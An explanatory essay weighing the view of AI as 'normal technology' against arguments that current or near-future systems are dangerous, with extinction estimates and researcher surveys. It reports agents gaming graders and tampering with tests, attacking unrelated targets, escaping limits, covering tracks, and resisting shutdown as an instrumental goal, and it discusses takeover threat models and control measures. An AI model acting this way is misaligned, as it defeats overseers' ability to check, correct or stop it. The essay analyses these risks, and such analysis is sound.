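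*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates this change to between 1880 and 1930. Electric motors saved energy, but Devine found it more important that factories got more output from the same capital and labour. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from 10 per cent in 1900 to 80 per cent in 1930. The gains from steam also came slowly. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830, about half a century after James Watt began selling his engine (cited in IMF, 2025).

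Some of this delay has no equivalent today. Factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild their production lines, whereas most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need for AI, and a subscription is cheap. Firms still have to decide who checks the AI's work and which jobs to redesign, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mostly depends on delays of this kind. But AI can help a firm reorganise, which an electric motor couldn't do, so the history of electricity doesn't give a good estimate of how long reorganisation will take this time.

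### Why people would stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have almost the same genes as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, The Ezra Klein Show's October 2026 interview with Narayanan, takes its title from this distinction. If the distinction is right, a very intelligent system is dangerous only if people also give it power, which they can choose not to do.

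*Lab vs. Life* lists the methods the essay refers to, including testing systems before release, monitoring them, giving each one only the capabilities its job requires, and using simpler, more trusted AIs to supervise the others. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. In July Narayanan compared the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who does none of the lifting but controls the machine. He and Kapoor think businesses will want this arrangement anyway, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

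They also doubt that AI can be vastly better than people at most tasks. No forecaster, however intelligent, could predict the weather precisely a year ahead, and they believe that many human activities are similarly unpredictable. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

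*AI is not normal technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, argues that both predictions are already failing. It cites research in which language models passed the median member of the public at forecasting and were on course to match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. Neither result refutes the predictions yet, because the models are only projected to match the best forecasters, not beat them, and changing someone's opinion in a debate is much easier than persuading them to harm themselves. Still, the forecasting prediction may well fail if the trend continues for even a year after models match the best forecasters.

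Another reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. The reply grants that there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but points out that Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew. This is a good argument against the claim that superintelligence is an incoherent idea, but a weaker one against the claim about power, since even a genius has little power when locked in a room.

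The bigger problem is whether anyone will keep AI systems under control. The LessWrong critique argues that companies in a race may accept errors to move faster, and the break-ins of summer 2026 happened at companies that had strong commercial reasons to control their agents. Narayanan answered in July that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian whether or not those systems were aligned, so people should use policy and politics to prevent it. This is a good reason to keep control, but it isn't evidence that people will. *Lab vs. Life* concludes that the thesis rests entirely on a prediction that no quick route leads to extremely general AI, and a choice to keep people in the loop.

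### Has AI already spread faster?

A survey that both sides discuss found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may be the fastest-spreading technology ever.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of these people hardly used it. The same survey estimated that people used AI for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, and that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures imply that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it. Personal computers were also far more expensive. In their guide they add that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost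 a year after ChatGPT got models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day.

These numbers are from 2024 and 2025, before agents could do a day's work on their own, so they are a poor guide to how much people use AI now. Even at the time, the two camps disagreed about the facts. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year before. The surveys presumably counted different uses and asked different doctors, but anyone who read only one of them would badly misjudge the other side's case.

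A better objection from the AI Futures Project is that the average user doesn't matter much. It expects the most aggressive adopters to set the pace, above all the AI companies, followed by governments and armed forces. Hospitals can take 20 years to trust a new tool without delaying a company that uses AI to build better AI.

The LessWrong critique adds that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and isn't evidence of how strange the technology is. A machine that eventually does all human thinking would be unlike electricity even if it took 50 years to spread. This is true, but Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly offering advice for the next few decades, which depends a great deal on the speed of adoption.

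### AI that improves itself

The sharpest disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors that design better ones still. Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted their position on it. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it, and that their framework would hold even if it happened. In a footnote they conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement was achieved. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement.

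They still don't think it would transform society quickly. In the July keynote, Narayanan treated self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate developments, none of which guarantees the others. He thinks current models may be good enough to transform the economy, but only over a couple of decades. An AI that improved itself in the laboratory couldn't cure cancer there, because testing a treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

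Narayanan also doubts that near-term self-improvement would go very far. Like Marcus, he thinks AI does best where answers can be checked, and he considers creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task". He said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. Experts have since found some of the mathematics AI produced in the autumn highly original, which counts against his remark. But proofs can be checked, so these results don't undermine his distinction between checkable and open-ended work. When his group gave agents open-ended AI research to do, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

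Critics answer that sufficiently capable AI would remove the bottlenecks itself. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, September 2026) argues that the only real disagreement left is whether AI will come to do everything a person can do. Companies can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task, including managing other AIs, and train the next model on the recordings. If this works, AI would take over deciding and delivering as well as coding, and the software calculation above would no longer apply.

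Some delays would still remain. If a drug's effects take five years to appear, neither a human nor an AI manager can observe them in one. But AI could plausibly shorten delays that come from meetings, paperwork or a shortage of skilled people by a lot. Kapoor and colleagues also treat bottlenecks as changeable, and want to find out whether simulation could speed up drug testing and how regulators might be reformed. The more of the delay people can remove, the less reason there is to expect, based on history, that it will last decades.

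Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis, that AI has to pass through products, users and institutions before it affects society, as "almost tautological". Nearly any future fits that claim, so it is hard to falsify. They also decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think such forecasts make sense only within the opposing worldview. However, evidence can count against their prediction that economic transformation will take decades.

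### Jobs and growth so far

General economic figures fit this view. Derek Thompson, a journalist who set out both sides of the debate in May 2026, noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but radiologists' employment and pay are still rising. Narayanan adds that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation was nearly as good as theirs almost a decade ago.

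Layoffs also provide little evidence of mass replacement. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing mass-layoff notices to disclose whether AI was a cause. Willison (2026), a programmer who discussed Narayanan and Kapoor's June essay, agreed with them that the data don't show AI causing mass unemployment. In every case Narayanan and Kapoor examined, the company that blamed AI for job cuts was already under financial pressure. But firms that stop hiring don't file layoff notices, and three studies published later in 2026 suggest that AI's effect on jobs is more likely to appear in hiring.

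These studies compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. If AI is reducing employment, the more exposed occupations should do worse than the less exposed ones after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

- **United States.** Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers. In a 2025 paper based on payroll records, they had put a similar gap at 13 per cent after allowing for the fortunes of individual firms.
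- **France.** The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. It found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed.
- **Canada.** Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

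The Canadian result is a reason to be cautious about the other two. If young people are also having trouble finding jobs that AI can't do, something else, such as a weak economy, must explain at least part of the decline. But such a cause can't easily explain why the gap in the United States and France is wider in occupations exposed to AI. Most likely, AI has led some employers to hire fewer beginners while keeping their existing staff.

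On balance this supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since they didn't predict that nothing would happen or that everyone would be safe. They wrote in 2025 that their expectations about work were towards the aggressive end of the range among economists. But a gap of 19 per cent has opened in less than four years, which is fast for a technology whose effects are supposed to take decades, even if the gap affects only one age group. It also complicates their account of software engineering, because a firm can need just as many experienced engineers to make decisions and deliver software, yet have less use for the beginners who used to do much of the coding.

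### What would count against the thesis

The employment gap would become a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view if it spread within a few years to experienced workers, and then to total employment in exposed occupations, in several countries at once. Further losses among beginners alone wouldn't refute their view, because they expect an uneven change that takes 20 years, and steam and electricity destroyed particular jobs too.

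Productivity would be a stronger test. Narayanan says that no single capability will suddenly unlock AI's economic value. He would be wrong about this if, soon after a jump in what the models could do, output per hour grew at twice its usual rate for three or four years in many industries. The evidence against him would be especially strong if heavily regulated fields such as medicine and law reorganised nearly as fast as software companies.

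A recession could also cause job losses across many occupations, so employment figures alone would not show that AI was the cause. Firms produce less in a recession, but they would produce as much as before or more if AI were replacing workers on a large scale.

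## The view that current systems are dangerous or may soon be

Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep AI under control because uncontrolled AI makes costly mistakes. Many other specialists doubt that the companies can do this at their present speed, though they worry mostly about future systems. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent but considers the risk from existing models low.

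Three arguments lead to this view. People may use capable AI to do harm, AI systems may act against their developers' intentions, or AI may take over AI research and speed it up until nobody can check the results. The evidence for each is different, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

### People misusing capable systems

The case for worrying about misuse goes as follows:

1. Some people would do enormous harm if they had the skill. (True with or without AI)
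2. Current models have some of that skill, especially for breaking into computers. (Present systems)
3. Developers' safeguards don't stop every determined user. (Present systems)
4. Better models will supply the skill to kill very large numbers of people, for instance with a biological weapon. (Successors)

If all this is true, somebody will eventually use a model for a mass attack, unless safeguards improve faster than the models do.

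There is good evidence that AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, wrote in July that two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show them doing so. She was explaining why she had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies.

The claim about mass killing is much less secure. Levskaya's objection that a virus design is useless without long laboratory work applies to it. The best reply is that a model only has to get a moderately skilled person past the steps where such attempts usually fail, rather than replace a biologist.

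Amodei argues that misuse depends on which safeguards developers build in and how they test them. But safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, because a thief with a copy can train them out. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic and had enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms.

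Nothing in this argument requires AGI or a machine with goals of its own, which is why Das can accept it.

### Systems acting against their developers

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which developers reward agents for good results. A program or another model scores the results, but the score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. For example, an agent that has to make software pass its tests can get a perfect score by fixing the software or by tampering with the tests.

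Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, bases his argument on this kind of training, which he knows well because he helped invent the version that uses human feedback. With the steps written out, it is roughly this:

1. Developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, and reward measures what the developers want imperfectly. (Present systems)
2. Some of the resulting agents cheat, break out of their limits and cover their tracks. (Present systems)
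3. A much more capable agent with goals like these would do better by escaping human control, since people could otherwise correct it or switch it off. (Successors)
4. If it were far more capable than people, they could not regain control. (Successors)

Christiano concludes that if anyone builds superintelligence without much better alignment, people will permanently lose control of it, and most of them could die.

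The break-ins of summer 2026 are the main evidence for the claim about cheating. Amodei notes that OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring them. They did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scientific panel set up by the United Nations examined the incident and concluded that people's success in stopping it gives no assurance that they could control more capable systems. The incident also doesn't show that people would be unable to control such systems.

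One reply to the common objection that a machine can't want anything is that wanting, in the sense that matters, doesn't require feelings. A chess program, for example, will take your queen without having any desires. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to rely on this objection. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now counts his earlier arguments among those that occur to people first and already have well-known replies. He remains unsure how worried to be.

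The inference from cheating to seizing power is harder to defend, because cheating on a test is very different from planning to disempower humanity, and developers have strong reasons to train the cheating out. Pessimists reply that training can punish only the cheating that the grader catches, so it may also teach agents to cheat where they won't be caught. How often this happens has to be measured, and results for today's models may not hold for more capable ones.

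The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades, goes much further than Christiano. Its position, set out in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), is that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very probably have the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome is human extinction. *The Problem* argues that progress won't stop at the human level, citing the board game Go, where AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within a year. But Go is similar to chess, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a poor guide to most valuable work.

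### AI research outrunning oversight

The July statement is mainly about automated AI research. The argument has these premises:

1. AI systems already do a large part of the work of building new AI systems. (Present systems)
2. Their successors will do all of it. (Successors)
3. Each generation will then build the next one faster. (Successors)
4. People's ability to check the new systems won't speed up to match. (Successors)
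5. No company or country will slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. (Present)

Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast ranges from several months to several years. He thinks the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the period since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

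Whether progress would accelerate like this depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. If doubling the total amount of research ever done more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, these researchers reach each doubling of efficiency sooner than the last. If doubling the research less than doubles the efficiency, each doubling takes longer, and progress doesn't accelerate. A shortage of chips for experiments could also hold back the acceleration. Christiano calls the existing evidence very uncertain but thinks it suggests that the feedback might be strong enough for progress to accelerate.

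Some evidence also concerns present systems. In an August report described by Maxwell, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from AI doing research on its own as low, but with less confidence than before, and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

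Self-improvement would make misalignment more dangerous, since a flawed system would be designing its successors. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, calls it "insane" to hand over the controls to a system that isn't clearly aligned (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### Who is alarmed, and about what

The best-known academics on this side are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. One of his main concerns is that thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it all, which people can't do. Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, argued in *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023) that a system might protect itself even if nobody intended it to, because staying switched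 on helps with almost any goal. He also worried about people who would build a destructive system on purpose. Both signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The 1,171 company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 made a more modest claim. They wrote that there is "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and didn't mention extinction. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI.

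The signatories gave very different reasons in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google said only that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should introduce it deliberately. Narayanan and Kapoor might have written the same thing, so we can't infer much from a signature about how likely the signatory thinks disaster is.

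Coxon's warning of 8 September was much stronger. He objected to the race between companies. Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon said many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic understood it but raced because it believed itself the only responsible laboratory. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake.

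Hubinger defended Anthropic's intentions but wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

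Amodei did not favour slowing down AI until 2026, when he was persuaded by two events. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

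Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until their security is good enough to prevent theft. Without that security, if they slowed down later for safety, a rival could steal the models or methods and race ahead. He thinks fixing the security could take 6 to 12 months, and admits few people share this view.

### What a 10 per cent chance of extinction means

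Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes something will happen. Someone who gives an event a 10 per cent chance should consider a bet on it at odds of 9 to 1 against to be fair, although a winning bet on human extinction could never be collected.

People often reach these numbers by splitting the event into steps. In November Christiano saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down. Combined with a 30 per cent chance of losing control of such a system, that gives a 10 per cent risk, while a 3 per cent chance of losing control gives a 1 per cent risk. No one has built a superintelligence, so people can't calculate the chance of losing control from past cases. They estimate it by weighing arguments like the ones above, and two careful people can easily differ by a factor of ten.

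In September, Paul Christiano estimated the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He said these estimates were his subjective beliefs and didn't come from a precise model. By mid-November he had told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin reports that Christiano changed his estimate partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

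These numbers measure different things, which is easy to overlook when comparing them. Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years. Christiano was talking about an AI takeover, which many people might survive, within one year. Nanda gave no date in the remark that the press quoted. Estimates can also depend on what developers do. Christiano thinks the risk over the next year is well above 10 per cent if they press ahead at full speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sums up his view as a 50 per cent chance of disaster in that case, without giving a time limit.

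Even one person's figures can differ. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton giving a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and saying in 2024 that he thinks the risk is more than 50 per cent. Hinton has said that the higher figure is his own view and that he gives a lower one in public to allow for colleagues who disagree with him.

Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. To check a weather forecaster, you can collect all the days on which she gave a 30 per cent chance of rain and see whether it rained on about 30 per cent of them. Extinction can happen only once, and no one would be left to check the forecast. Survival wouldn't tell us much either. Suppose you think the risk over the next decade is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent. If humanity survives the decade, you should still give the 10 per cent figure a 48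 per cent chance of having been right, because survival was very likely under both figures.

A rough estimate of the risk can still be useful. Gowers points out that if mathematicians reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. So the risk doesn't have to be anywhere near 10 per cent to justify a good deal of work. But the same reasoning would justify work on almost any imaginable catastrophe, so it still matters whether the arguments behind the estimate are good.

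### What 25 researchers said in interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, a year before Coxon resigned. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

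Eighteen researchers described it as a risk that makes the others worse, and 17 feared that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet 16 researchers also raised technical doubts about explosive growth, with 11 mentioning a shortage of computing power. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and many expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

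The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new breakthroughs. One company researcher described watching confident predictions of failure turn out wrong every couple of years. A professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture, and a doctoral student said that an academic who raises the subject risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". The sceptics said that companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

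The interviews by Field and colleagues are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many are on each side. The figure of 20 out of 25 doesn't mean that 80 per cent of AI researchers agree. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, finding some by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts and a training programme for alignment researchers. People who think the topic is silly probably declined more often. Krueger is also among the researchers who are alarmed.

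### Are the warnings marketing?

In 2025, Kersting called the companies' talk of danger a sales pitch. He could have meant that they don't believe it, or that they believe it and also profit from it. There is much better evidence that they profit from it than that they don't believe it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that sceptics see warnings from AI companies as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei means what he writes but isn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf adds that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, for instance by requiring its rivals to adopt testing it already does.

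The companies' conduct also fits poorly with their statements. According to Axios, New York legislator Alex Bores told his followers that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need their rivals' agreement to slow down. "If you’re doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down," he told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

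There is much less evidence that the researchers are pretending. Coxon gave up shares that a marketing campaign would have made more valuable. Hinton and Bengio don't work for the companies that sell the leading models. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote a paper on AI safety in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Field and colleagues kept their interviewees anonymous, so the answers brought the interviewees' employers no publicity, and most interviewees still called automated research a severe risk.

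According to the Reuters report, Anthropic also plans to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning would be odd as marketing, but it is weak evidence that the company is sincere, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Most likely, then, the researchers believe their warnings, and the executives' policy proposals still deserve suspicion. But sincere people can be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

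## What surveys of AI researchers show

Quoting Hubinger, Christiano and LeCun doesn't show how common their views are among the many thousands of people who do AI research. Several groups have surveyed large numbers of researchers to find out, and the two best-known results seem to contradict each other. In a 2023 survey, half of the researchers gave at least a 5 per cent chance to human extinction or something about as bad. Only 3 per cent of those in a different survey, in 2024, named that kind of catastrophe as their greatest worry about AI.

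The 5 per cent comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers. The 3 per cent comes from a University College London team, which wrote in summer 2024 to almost 100,000 people who had posted AI papers online. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that survey. The team asked mainly for opinions because it distrusts surveys that ask researchers to predict the future.

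The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its members for a 2025 report. Severin Field's 2025 survey was much smaller but covered what researchers know as well as what they think. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a few hundred people who periodically answer new forecasting questions. Some of its members are economists and policy specialists, so it isn't purely a survey of AI researchers.

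| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 authors, 15% of those reached | Probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| University College London | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors in the analysis; response rate 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
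| AAAI | Published 2025 | 475 members | How likely is "scaling up current AI approaches" to produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 researchers and engineers, about 10% of those invited | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | April–May 2026 | Standing panel of experts | When will AI beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it does so this century? | Median 2050 |

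### Five per cent and three per cent

A hypothetical computer vision researcher answers both of the big surveys. In October 2023 she gets the AI Impacts question about extinction. She thinks there is a one in three chance that people will ever build AI far more capable than themselves, and a 15 per cent chance of permanent disaster if they do. She multiplies the two and answers 5 per cent. The following June, the London team asks her for the one thing that worries her most. A fake video of a politician has just gone round her family's group chat, so she types "fake news and videos", and the team records her answer under misinformation.

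The same researcher could be among the half of AI Impacts respondents who gave catastrophe at least a 5 per cent chance and the 97 per cent of London respondents who didn't mention it, without having changed her mind. AI Impacts asked how likely an outcome was, while the London team asked which worry came first, and hers could be something she can already see happening.

The London result would have been the same if every respondent had thought extinction 20 per cent likely, as long as nearly all of them put another worry ahead of it. The share for existential risk was also low because the team sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 codes. Even the most common code, malicious use, covered only 10.6 per cent of them. Existential risk, at 3.4 per cent, was not far behind privacy (4.0) and bias (4.5), and those low shares don't mean that AI researchers don't care about privacy or bias.

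AI Impacts asked about extinction or severe disempowerment in one question, but the London team coded "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) separately from existential risk. It also had separate codes for "alignment and control" (4.0), "advanced AI" (2.0) and unspecified "safety" fears (1.6). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12 per cent, which would make the combined category the most common worry in the survey. The real share is probably lower, because one answer could carry up to three codes and the sum may count some people twice. Combining codes also raises the totals for other topics. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Some of those people may also have had a catastrophe in mind, such as a terrorist attack with an engineered virus.

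Karanam, who did most of the coding, presents the 3 per cent figure in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as a corrective to media hype, but adds that it "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling future AI. That seems right. O'Donovan and colleagues go further, concluding that researchers see AI as "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. That doesn't follow, because someone who mainly fears criminals using AI may also think AI is extremely powerful. Amodei shares that fear.

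The AI Impacts figure has a different weakness. Respondents had to give a number even if they had never thought about the subject, and 5 per cent is a natural answer for someone who means "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The results over time are weak evidence of this. AI Impacts has asked all its respondents how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, and the median probability for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although researchers changed their minds about much else over those years. Opinion on this question may be unusually stable, or many respondents may be choosing the same small number by default.

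Suppose the vision researcher really believes her 5 per cent, and by disaster she means extinction. With about eight billion people alive, that is 400 million expected deaths, by the sort of calculation Gowers uses. Someone who worried in proportion would be unlikely to put fake videos first. She could answer that worry is a feeling and doesn't scale with expected deaths, or that extinction is decades away and misinformation is here now. Or she could admit that she made up the 5 per cent in ten seconds and wouldn't defend it. If most respondents would admit the same, it is misleading to report that "half of AI researchers think there is at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction", even if half of them did enter 5 per cent or more.

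The best way to find out would be to ask the same people both kinds of question, and AI Impacts came fairly close. It asked how much concern each of eleven possible harms deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86 per cent saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73 per cent said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses. AI Impacts also asked some respondents about other people's fears of future AI, and 55 per cent of them said these fears came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. The people behind the 5 per cent figure therefore look a lot like those who answered the London survey, and the apparent contradiction comes mostly from the questions.

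### How the wording changes the answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions took the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some questions told respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people ("high-level machine intelligence"), which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich also thought the survey focused on how much to worry, while policymakers need a careful analysis of the risks. Such an analysis would identify which system does the damage, how, and what might stop it, whereas AI Impacts asked only for the final number.

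Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that at least one survey should include the question, though not to the exclusion of other topics, because it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously. This is a good answer to the complaint that the question isn't worth asking, but it doesn't address the suspicion that asking it leads respondents to give higher estimates.

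There is some evidence on that, because AI Impacts varied the wording on purpose. Each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random:

| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Any future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

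In the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues call these answers mostly consistent, and they are close to the 5 per cent median from the more general question about good and bad outcomes. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single wording. But all four questions mention extinction, so none of them can show what respondents would have said unprompted.

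The middle row is also odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together, yet it got the higher number. With this many respondents, the gap is too big to be chance. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent. Presumably a disaster is easier to imagine when you are told how it would happen. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded.

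Framing has a much larger effect on dates. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable in the same sense. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be similar, but the combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. People who were given a probability and asked for the number of years also put human-level AI 17 years away, while those who were given the years and asked for the probability put it 34 years away.

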